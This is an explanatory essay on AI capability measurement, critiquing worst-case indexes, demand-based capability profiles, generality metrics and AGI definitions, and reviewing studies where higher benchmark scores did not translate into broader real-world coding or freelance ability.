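Here $\tau$ is a task that the battery's sampling rule $\mu_B$ picks at random, and $s_\tau(\pi)$ is the system's score on it, from 0 to 1. If a planning battery draws short tasks 70% of the time and long ones 30%, a system that scores 0.9 on the short tasks and 0.5 on the long ones has a battery score of 0.78.

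Batteries belong to families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use. Most indexes would average the scores within a family, but Chojecki takes the lowest:

$$F_f(\pi) = \inf_{B \in \mathcal{B}_f} F(\pi, B)$$

$F$ is either the plain battery score or a version that also penalises cost and uncertainty, and $\mathcal{B}_f$ is the set of batteries in family $f$. The index is the whole list of worst scores, one per family. It determines a system's level on a scale from 0, for narrow systems that need constant oversight, to 4, which Chojecki equates with artificial general intelligence (AGI). To reach a level, a system must meet a threshold in every family and still meet it when testers change the batteries slightly. (Level 4 also requires sustained self-improvement, for which he defines a separate coefficient.)

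Here is an invented system, with a threshold of 0.60 in each family.

| Family | Scores on its batteries | Average | Index entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.88, 0.84, 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Planning | 0.74, 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Tool use | 0.92, 0.90, 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.34 |

The system would pass in all three families based on its average scores, but based on its worst scores it fails in tool use and so misses the level. If the 0.34 comes from a real weakness, perhaps with an unfamiliar kind of software, the worst score is more useful than the average to anyone who might need that software.

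But the 0.34 could also come from a bad battery. If 30% of a battery's tasks reject correct answers, a perfect system scores only 0.70 on it and can't reach a level that requires 0.75. Averaging across batteries would dilute that error, but taking the minimum does not. Chance errors also lower the minimum. Suppose a system's true score is 0.80 on every battery in a family, with a standard error of 0.05. Its worst score will average about 0.72 if the family has ten batteries and about 0.67 if it has a hundred, so adding batteries makes the system look weaker. A worst-case index therefore needs audited batteries and an allowance for noise much more than an average does.

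Chojecki leaves the choice of families to whoever builds the scale. In an earlier paper, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), he chose ten axes himself, including planning, memory, coordination between agents, and work done per dollar. His default thresholds for the top level included 0.90 for planning, 0.70 for coordination and 0.60 for self-revision. He combined the axes into a weighted geometric mean rather than a list of worst scores. The levels also had different meanings. Level 2 was for systems that had improved themselves for at least seven days in a row, while in the later paper it is for broadly capable assistants with short memories.

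### The distance between two batteries

No one can run every possible battery, so Chojecki needs a way to infer a system's score on one battery from its score on another. He first groups batteries that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. Two batteries are equivalent if someone can turn one into the other by reordering tasks within a family, relabelling random seeds, changing the units for costs, or rescaling scores without changing their order.

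Stretching the scale can change which system has the higher average. Suppose system A scores 0.5 on both of a battery's tasks, while system B scores 0.2 and 0.7. A's average is higher, at 0.50 to 0.45. Squaring every score preserves the order on each task, but now B's average is higher, at 0.265 to 0.25. Chojecki requires that the changes preserve all evaluation statistics, which would rule this one out, along with nearly every other stretching if the statistic is an average.

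The companion paper *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (2025) replaces each score with its percentile in the distribution of scores on that task, which doesn't change when the score scale is stretched. However, if the distribution comes from the system's own runs, strong and weak systems both get percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only the position of the pass mark separates them.

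Equivalence in this sense covers little more than relabelled copies. Two mathematics tests by different authors are not equivalent, even if they rank every model in the same order. Chojecki measures how similar such tests are using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a system's four runs on one battery score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and its runs on another score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each score has to move by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1.

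### What the coverage bound can guarantee

The bound relates this distance to the difference in a system's scores:

$$|F(\pi,B) - F(\pi,B')| \le L \cdot d(B,B')$$

The constant $L$ limits how fast scores can change with distance. Suppose $L$ is 2 and a system scored 0.80 on battery $B$.

| Distance to the untested battery | Largest possible difference | Possible scores on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
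| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 1.00 |

The bound would be useful to a buyer at a distance of 0.05, but at 0.30 it rules out only scores below 0.20, since no score can exceed 1. Predicting a score to within 0.05 would require a tested battery no more than 0.025 away.

If every possible battery lies within a distance $\delta$ of some tested battery, the bound covers the whole space. In the companion paper, Chojecki concludes that testers needn't obsess over particular tests as long as they sample enough of them. He compares this to students who prepare for a mathematics olympiad with past papers and learn the underlying logic. By his rule, a system that meets a threshold on every tested battery scores at least the threshold minus $2L\delta$ on all the others. With a threshold of 0.90, $L = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this guarantees only 0.70. The bound itself guarantees 0.80, but guaranteeing 0.90 everywhere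 would still require a perfect score on every tested battery.

The bound is mathematically sound, but it follows almost immediately from the assumption that $L$ exists and is small. Chojecki has measured neither $L$ nor $d$ for any real benchmark. Assuming a small $L$ also means assuming that there is no contamination. Suppose a system has memorised a benchmark's answers and scores 0.95 on it, but only 0.35 on fresh tasks at a distance of 0.01. Then $L$ is at least 60, and the bound is useless at nearly any distance.

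A more basic problem is that the companion paper uses the system's own scores on both batteries to calculate the distance between them. Testers would have to run the untested battery to calculate the distance, and by then they would know the score. In the example with four runs, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, and their difference of 0.1 is exactly the distance. So the bound may amount to little more than the fact that similar sets of scores have similar averages.

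The number of batteries needed is also a problem. If batteries differ along $k$ dimensions that each run from 0 to 1, covering the space to within 0.05 takes at least $10^k$ batteries, or a thousand for three dimensions and a million for six. Chojecki's space has at least one dimension for every task in a battery. Real benchmarks may differ along far fewer dimensions, as the high correlations between their scores suggest, but that would be an empirical finding that doesn't follow from his geometry.

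His practical advice still holds despite these objections. Someone with a limited budget should choose benchmarks that are far apart instead of ten near-copies. To do this, they need to know the distance between benchmarks before running them. They could estimate it from other systems' scores, but the estimate would again depend on a particular set of models. They could also estimate it from descriptions of the tasks themselves, which researchers have developed a method for producing.

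### Rating what each task demands

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, describes tasks and AI systems on the same scales. It first appeared in a preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), and *Nature* published Zhou and colleagues' paper in April 2026.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it, which make a task harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. For example, a question with ten easy sums is more likely to produce an error than a question with one, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. A separate number records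 how hard the answer is to guess.

The preprint's example is a classic test of social understanding. Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Each scale has a written guide with three sample tasks per level, and GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 tasks from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of tasks and then agreed on a common rating for each. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. This shows that people and the model apply the guides similarly, though not that the ratings are correct. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no correct ratings exist for comparison.

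### From demands to a capability profile

A capability profile is a description of a system by several ability levels instead of one number. ADeLe builds one as follows.

1. Run the system on the rated tasks.
2. For one scale, such as natural science, keep the tasks on which no other demand is higher. This reduces the chance that failures come from a lack of some other ability.
3. Plot the share of tasks the system solves at each demand level and fit an S-shaped curve.
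4. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the system's ability.
5. Repeat for the other 17 scales.

For natural science, 3,785 tasks remained after the second step. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B solved 62% of them. Its curve gave an ability of 4.3, so it should solve about half of the tasks at level 4.3, more at lower levels and fewer at higher ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 level-5 tasks 500 times would lower the model's average to below 40%, just as adding hard questions to a benchmark lowers scores. Its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

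Adding new AI models to the analysis doesn't change it either, since the method uses only one system's results at a time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, can change for every model when new scores are added. But the 4.3 depends on the wording of the guides and on how GPT-4o applies them, so a different rating model could change it. Some scales are also based on much less evidence than natural science, such as verbal expression, for which the same filter leaves only about 290 tasks.

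A profile can predict failures that an average would miss. In one of the preprint's examples, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25, so comparing the averages would predict success. But the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2, so it will probably fail. The additive item response models used with the Epoch data would let the strong third ability make up for the weak second one if the task depended on both.

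The profiles also show that different changes to a model improve different abilities. Among the 15 models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length before answering were stronger in logic, mathematics, abstraction and understanding other minds. This pattern is hard to explain if a single general ability determines all of a model's scores.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to examine the benchmarks, and found that many tested abilities their makers hadn't mentioned, or lacked tasks at some levels of the abilities they were supposed to test. In an essay promoting the method, the ADeLe Team compares what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what the ratings suggest they measure. SciBench has the highest overlap, at 40%, and nine benchmarks have none. This standard is strict, because almost any written exam requires some reading and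 some knowledge. A benchmark that doesn't mention them can have a low overlap and still be a good test of its main subject.

### How well the profiles predict new results

The researchers trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models, using a task's 18 demands and its guessability to estimate the chance that the model would solve it. They measured the predictors by AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen task the model solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

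| Model | New examples of familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The small drop in AUROC from 0.82 to 0.80 is the most impressive part of this result, because predictions often get much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Using a model's average score as the prediction would give an AUROC of 0.5 on those tasks, since every task would get the same chance of success. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't show which problems the model will fail.

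Zhou and colleagues also compared their predictors with stronger baselines, which were language models fine-tuned to predict success and predictors that used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). On familiar tasks, the best baselines separated successes from failures about as well as the demand ratings did, but the demand ratings gave more accurate probabilities. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, the demand ratings were substantially better. This fits the team's explanation that a fine-tuned predictor picks up quirks of particular benchmarks, which a rating for logical reasoning leaves out.

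It is less clear how much of the success comes from the cognitive scales. Zhou and colleagues expected an important part of the predictability to come from how unusual, long and guessable a task is. Most models will fail a long, open-ended question more often than a short multiple-choice one, whatever the subject. The case for the other 16 scales depends on how much they improve predictions beyond these three features. The models tested are also old by now, with o1 among the strongest, and all the tasks are text questions rather than long jobs with tools.

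The ADeLe Team claims that single-number measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon predict less well than its profiles. That is very likely true for predicting success on individual tasks. But a leaderboard reader usually wants to know which of two models will do better on a new kind of work, and the essay doesn't directly compare the methods on that question. In Zhu's prediction test, a plain average of eleven benchmarks explained most of the variation in a twelfth, which suggests that it would be hard to do much better than an average.

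*Scales++* (2025), a paper by other researchers, uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of benchmark tasks, so that testing costs less.

### The case against factor analysis

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities changes very little between generations and because psychologists spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests. Neither is true of AI. Factor analysis detects only differences between test-takers, so if every current model can follow written English perfectly, no factor for that ability will appear. Nor will one appear for an ability that every model lacks.

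This is right, and it matters for claims about how capable AI is in general. It matters less to someone choosing between current models, because an ability they all share can't be a reason to prefer one.

Defining abilities in advance also doesn't guarantee diverse tests. Most of the 20 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues rated place no demand on spatial reasoning or on understanding other minds. ADeLe makes these gaps visible, whereas factor analysis would just return fewer factors. But ADeLe still can't measure much about an ability that hardly any tasks require.

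Models can have only the one, two or three abilities that various factor analyses found and still be "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. The team also considers these two views inconsistent, but a factor model includes a part specific to each benchmark, so a general factor that accounts for 75% of the variation leaves 25% for jaggedness.

Zhou and colleagues haven't shown that ADeLe's 18 abilities are separate in AI models either. They found mostly low or moderate correlations between the demands that tasks place on these abilities, so tasks that need a lot of logic, for example, don't always need a lot of medical knowledge. But these correlations describe the tasks, and models that are good at logic could still nearly always be good at medicine too.

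Specialists chose the 18 scales by adapting earlier lists of human and animal abilities, leaving out some that made little sense for text models, such as hearing. The ADeLe Team says this choice turned out not to matter much, as long as researchers then test how well the scales predict results. That makes the list easier to defend, because nobody has to accept that the scales are the true components of intelligence, but it also means that accurate predictions don't show that they are.

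### Generality without intelligence

Dhar and colleagues want to drop the idea of components. They distinguish three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that systems should do well across many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent this, and that a real property called intelligence explains it. They argue that evaluation needs only the first. They measure generality as the expected score over a whole range of tasks, without making any claim about what goes on inside a model.

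As evidence, they plot models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles against their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The two rank the models quite differently, which shows that a puzzle score is a poor guide to what users like. But other pairs of benchmarks agree much better, so this one mismatch doesn't show that a shared dimension is useless for prediction.

They also argue that testing on many tasks gives stronger guarantees about new ones. Suppose that a tester draws $n$ tasks at random from the whole range, with $m$ questions on each. Then the gap between a model's measured and true average performance is, with high probability, at most on the order of

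$$\sqrt{\frac{C + \ln(n/\delta)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{C + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ reflects how complex the models are and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The first term is the error from asking a limited number of questions on each task, and the second is the error from trying a limited number of tasks. In the next step of the proof, however, Dhar and colleagues replace the whole expression with one that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{nm}$. That would mean that more questions on the same few tasks are as good as more tasks, which is wrong because the second term doesn't depend on $m$.

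If a model's true success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model has roughly a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the errors in percentage points are as follows.

| Tasks | Questions per task | Error from choice of tasks | Error from choice of questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
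| 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

With ten tasks, asking a hundred times as many questions barely reduces the error, but spreading the original thousand questions over a hundred tasks cuts it by more than half. The corrected argument therefore supports Dhar and colleagues' practical conclusion even better than their own version, since only a greater variety of tasks reduces the larger error. The argument holds only if testers choose the tasks at random, which benchmark makers rarely do.

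Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences, so they add a second measure. They order tasks by difficulty $h$ and let $\psi(h)$ be the model's success rate at each difficulty. The spread of this curve is

$$S = \sqrt{\int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\, \psi(h)\, dh}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty weighted by success. They define a model's generality as $1/S$, so a model that solves all the easy tasks and then fails scores higher than one with scattered successes. We can try this on ten levels of difficulty with sums in place of the integrals.

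| Model | Levels it solves | Average score | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 | 50% | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| B | 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 50% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| C | All ten | 100% | 9.1 | 0.11 |

Models A and B have the same average, but A is more predictable. A is the better choice for a level-4 task, which the average doesn't show. Model C solves everything but gets the lowest value of the three, because the formula doesn't adjust for how much a model solves. The formula therefore makes sense only for comparing models with similar averages. In those comparisons, the curve of success against difficulty adds information that the average lacks. ADeLe uses the same kind of curve for each of its scales.

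The proposal still leaves it to whoever runs the test to choose the representative sample of tasks that Dhar and colleagues ask for.

### Definitions of AGI based on human abilities

The oldest way to decide which abilities to test is to copy the tests that psychologists give to people. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes an approach called Psychometric AI, in which a machine counts as intelligent if and only if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence. The paper objects that such tests rely on assumptions about the test-taker that are likely to be false of computers. A person who can complete number sequences can probably do much else, but a program might contain only a routine for number sequences and another for verbal analogies.

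In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a more systematic version based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the dominant account of the structure of human abilities. As Chojecki describes it, the proposal compares an AI system with well-educated adults on knowledge, reading and writing, reasoning with new problems, working memory, long-term memory, vision, hearing, speed and mathematics. Under this definition, a system is an AGI if it matches them in all of these areas.

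Hendrycks and colleagues based their list on human abilities rather than on what current AI does well, which makes it a natural starting point for assessing a claim about human-level breadth. The list includes long-term memory, for example, which a leaderboard of question-and-answer benchmarks would probably never test.

The theory, though, came from factor analysis of people's test scores. It describes how people differ from each other, and the differences between AI systems may have another structure. Zhou and colleagues left working memory and processing speed out of ADeLe because they thought these revealed little about AI. Chollet disagrees with including the knowledge and skills people have already acquired, which psychologists call crystallized abilities, and would test only the ability to learn new ones. Chojecki thinks models of human cognition are useful but insufficient, because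 people usually define AGI by results, so he adds tool use, teamwork and cost.

Combining the abilities into one number brings back the problem the profile was meant to solve. Chojecki writes that, in spirit, the definition doesn't allow strengths to hide severe deficits. The ADeLe Team notes, however, that Hendrycks and colleagues also calculate a percentage. If ten abilities counted equally, a system with full marks on nine and no long-term memory would score 90%, the same as one that scored 90% on all ten. Only the profile shows that the first system would forget a client's instructions by the next day.

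The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also published a list of abilities in June 2025, and Google DeepMind released one in March 2026. The OECD has experts assign AI systems to levels instead of calculating the levels from test results. The ADeLe Team accepts that this is simpler and may suit policymakers, but objects that all three proposals rate systems without rating tasks on the same scales. For example, if a system reaches 40% of the adult level in working memory, a law firm still can't tell whether the system will cope with a 200-page contract, because nobody has measured how much working memory the contract requires.

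## Cases where higher scores did not come with broader ability

### Losing access to the higher-scoring model

In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The ban lasted 19 days, and most developers who had adopted the model moved to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. If that 10.8-point lead meant Fable 5 was more useful for programming in general, its users should have got less done during the ban.

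In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tested this with data from GitHub, where programmers share code. They propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, and merging it adds the change to the project. Hua followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

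Comparing the two models' merge rates directly would mostly show differences between the developers who chose them. On seven days in July and August, pull requests that named Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 points higher than those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. The ban avoids much of this problem because developers didn't choose when to lose Fable 5.

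Hua's method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that Fable 5 users merge 94% of their pull requests when they have the model and 91% during the ban, while the comparison group falls from 92% to 90% over the same days. Fable 5 users lost 3 points, but 2 of those also disappeared for people the ban didn't affect, so the method attributes 1 point to the model. The full version is

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta_0\,\text{Before}_{it} + \beta_1\,\text{Access}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{Restored}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

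where $Y_{it}$ is 1 if a pull request that developer $i$ opened on day $t$ got merged within a week, and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ allows for lasting differences between developers, $\gamma_t$ for anything that affected everyone on the same day, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for chance. The other three terms mark Fable 5 users' pull requests before the release, during the three days of access, and after access returned. The effect of having Fable 5, compared with the ban, is the average of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.

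That effect was +1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The coefficient $\beta_0$ compares two periods in which nobody had Fable 5, so it should be close to zero. It was −2.6 (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the effect Hua was looking for. Merge rates evidently move by a few points for reasons unrelated to the model.

Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched models at five ordinary upgrades between April and September 2026. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). In a set of six upgrades, developers who switched had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

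### Why a better model might not show up in merges

During the ban, Fable 5 users merged about 92% of their pull requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about 8 points. The top of Hua's interval is 4.3 points, more than half of that, so the data are compatible both with Fable 5 having no effect and with it halving the number of pull requests left unmerged after a week. The largest benefit compatible with the upgrade results is much smaller, but the developers in that analysis chose when to switch and might have changed their work at the same time.

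A merge is also weak evidence of code quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. If Fable 5 wrote cleaner code, or saved its users an hour of corrections before they opened the pull request, the merge rate would probably stay the same.

Hua anticipated this and looked at outcomes that had more room to change. Among pull requests that ran automated checks, 19% had at least one failure, and that share changed by only +0.3 percentage points after the upgrades (−1.4 to +2.0). This is better evidence than the merge rate because it doesn't depend on how easily authors are satisfied. But only about 1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, name the model in their description, and Hua's main analysis could use only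 those.

A higher score might, for three reasons, not bring better results elsewhere. The score might overstate the skill, for example because the model had seen the answers. The skill might be real but narrow, so that the model gets better at fixing reported bugs and at little else. Or the model might be better in general, but something other than the model limits the results. Testing the model on new tasks of the same kind would reveal an overstated score, and testing it on different kinds of tasks would reveal a narrow skill. Researchers can find out whether something else is the limit only by changing it, for instance by giving the model harder work.

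Hua thinks the main limit was that developers mostly give AI systems tasks the older model could already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half said they could fully hand off at most 20% of their work. The developers in Hua's data also didn't seem to give the newer models harder tasks. If that explanation is right, Fable 5 could have been much better at programming without its users getting more work merged. The study can't confirm the explanation because it had no way to vary how hard the tasks were.

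### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each patch. Five models wrote the AI patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

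Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR then divided every merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

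The true uncertainty is larger than that standard error, which leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. That rate is based on 47 patches and could easily be 55% or 81%. METR's figures imply an average benchmark score of about 58% and an unadjusted merge rate of about 23%, so the gap would still be sizeable, at about 16 points with the lower acceptance rate or 30 points with the higher one.

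The maintainers' reasons suggest that the score overstated the skill in some cases and that the skill was narrow in others. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, failures that better tests should have caught. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, flaws that SWE-bench has never tested for. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches and Claude Opus 4 had 60, so they scored almost the same on these tasks, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

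The best objection is that the models had only one attempt and nobody told them what the reviewers wanted, whereas a human contributor reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The gap shows that 60% is too high an estimate of the share of real bugs a model can fix unaided, but it is weaker evidence about what a model can do with a colleague's help.

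METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores (standard error 5.5). When it included only models that led the benchmark at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). So we can't tell from these data whether the gap is growing.

### Training for one coding benchmark

A narrow skill is easiest to see when researchers know exactly what a model was trained on. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven publicly available models that other groups had trained further on records of AI systems fixing bugs, the kind of work SWE-bench tests. They compared each one with the model it started from.

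Shibaev and colleagues chose new tasks from Django, which supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, so that any transferable skill would have a good chance of showing. In the generation task, a model writes the body of a function from its description. In completion, it gets the first half of a function and writes the rest. In repair, it gets a file with one broken function and an error report, and must find and fix the function. They used 359 functions and ran Django's own tests on the results. They also gave the models 341 self-contained programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

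Here are three of the seven models with their starting points.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (start) | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| Skywork-SWE | 38.0 | 68.8 | 57.7 | 41.8 | 27.3 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2 | 66.6 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (start) | 23.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 61.0 |
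| DeepSWE-Preview | 42.2 | 67.7 | 44.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 |

Skywork-SWE gained 31 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost almost 6 on the repair test, although both involve fixing broken Python code. Across all seven models and four new tests, scores fell in 18 comparisons and rose in 10. A leaderboard reader who took the 31-point gain as a gain in programming ability would have expected the other scores to rise too.

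Shibaev and colleagues describe this as an absence of transfer, but the detailed results are mixed. Six of the seven models got better at generation, by 0.3 to 4.7 points, while six got worse at completion and six at repair. The generation gains could be chance, because they are small and come from single runs, and four of the models share a starting point. They could also mean that a little of the skill carries over.

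The test conditions may also explain the losses. The models' developers measured the SWE-bench scores using harnesses with tools for exploring and editing code. In the Django tests, the models had to answer in one go without these tools. Training a model to explore a project before it writes anything may not help, and may even hurt, when it can't explore. Two of the seven models also sometimes failed to follow the required answer format. The result therefore shows that the skill depends on a particular way of working, but it doesn't rule out that the models learned something general about code.

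In a second experiment, Shibaev and colleagues did the training themselves, on one Django task at a time. All six models improved on the task they were trained on. On the other tasks, scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. One model gained 14.5 points on completion but lost 22.8 on repair.

These were small, openly available models with limited extra training, and companies build their best models very differently. Shibaev and colleagues accept that the leading models have improved at many kinds of programming, and that a large gap between a strong model and a weak one usually reflects ability. Their evidence is most relevant when a developer reports a jump on one benchmark and little else, as many papers about small models do.

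Two benchmarks with the same label may test different skills. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared the reference solutions for 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. It measured how widely each change spread through a project, how much code it added relative to what it removed, and how central the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. FEA-Bench and FeatBench are both benchmarks of "feature implementation", but FEA-Bench selects changes that add new functions or classes, while FeatBench excludes changes that add functions.

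### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete whole freelance projects. It contains 240 real projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and software, which together took professionals over 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the system's work with what the professional delivered. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the system's work is judged at least as good.

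*Remote Labor Index* put the best score at 2.5%, or six of 240 freelance projects, when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. Models could already solve about three quarters of SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, by then. This is a clear case of narrow skill, at least by the standard of the whole freelance market, but there was little reason to expect bug fixing to predict whether a model could design a ring or animate an advertisement.

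The scores have since risen quickly. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed 4.2%. In the latest results, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a slightly higher figure of 16.1% for Fable 5.)

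Fable 5 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, the model that Hua's developers fell back on with no visible loss. The lead of 18 projects is about two and a half standard errors, so it probably isn't luck. This supports the view that Fable 5 was better and that easy tasks or lenient approval kept the difference from showing in the merge data. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, though, because the testers allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and the other models $50. They set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more per word and they wanted most projects to finish within the limit.

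The rise since 2025 also comes from both better models and a better test set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Some of the earlier low scores may therefore have come from a weak set-up.

The researchers also tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge. They calibrated it on four older models, which human judges had passed 3.3% of the time. It passed the newer models far too often, so its scores overstated their skill.

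| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it would have produced a reasonable leaderboard. But its percentages made GPT-5.5 seem able to do nearly three times as much paid work as it could. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing bathroom picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file in the right program to catch this, and AI judges are weak at using such programs for the same reason that AI workers are.

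Time horizons don't carry over to this work either. METR's method is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but on the freelance projects the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. Models took minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they failed at quicker jobs such as transcribing music. An employer therefore can't use a horizon of several hours in software to determine which freelance jobs a model can do.

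Even a high score on this benchmark would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on it to accompany real usefulness, but point out that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained. Real jobs require people to find out what a client wants and to keep track of what happened last month.

Scores also depend on whether unfinished work gets credit. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on work from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results against written criteria that gave partial credit. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised the answer to whether AI could automate these jobs as "not yet". A report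 that meets two thirds of the criteria may still need a person to redo it, so a model can score 65% while automating very little of the work.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people. The benchmark's developer, ARC Prize Foundation, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while the best AI score was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A revision in April put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%.

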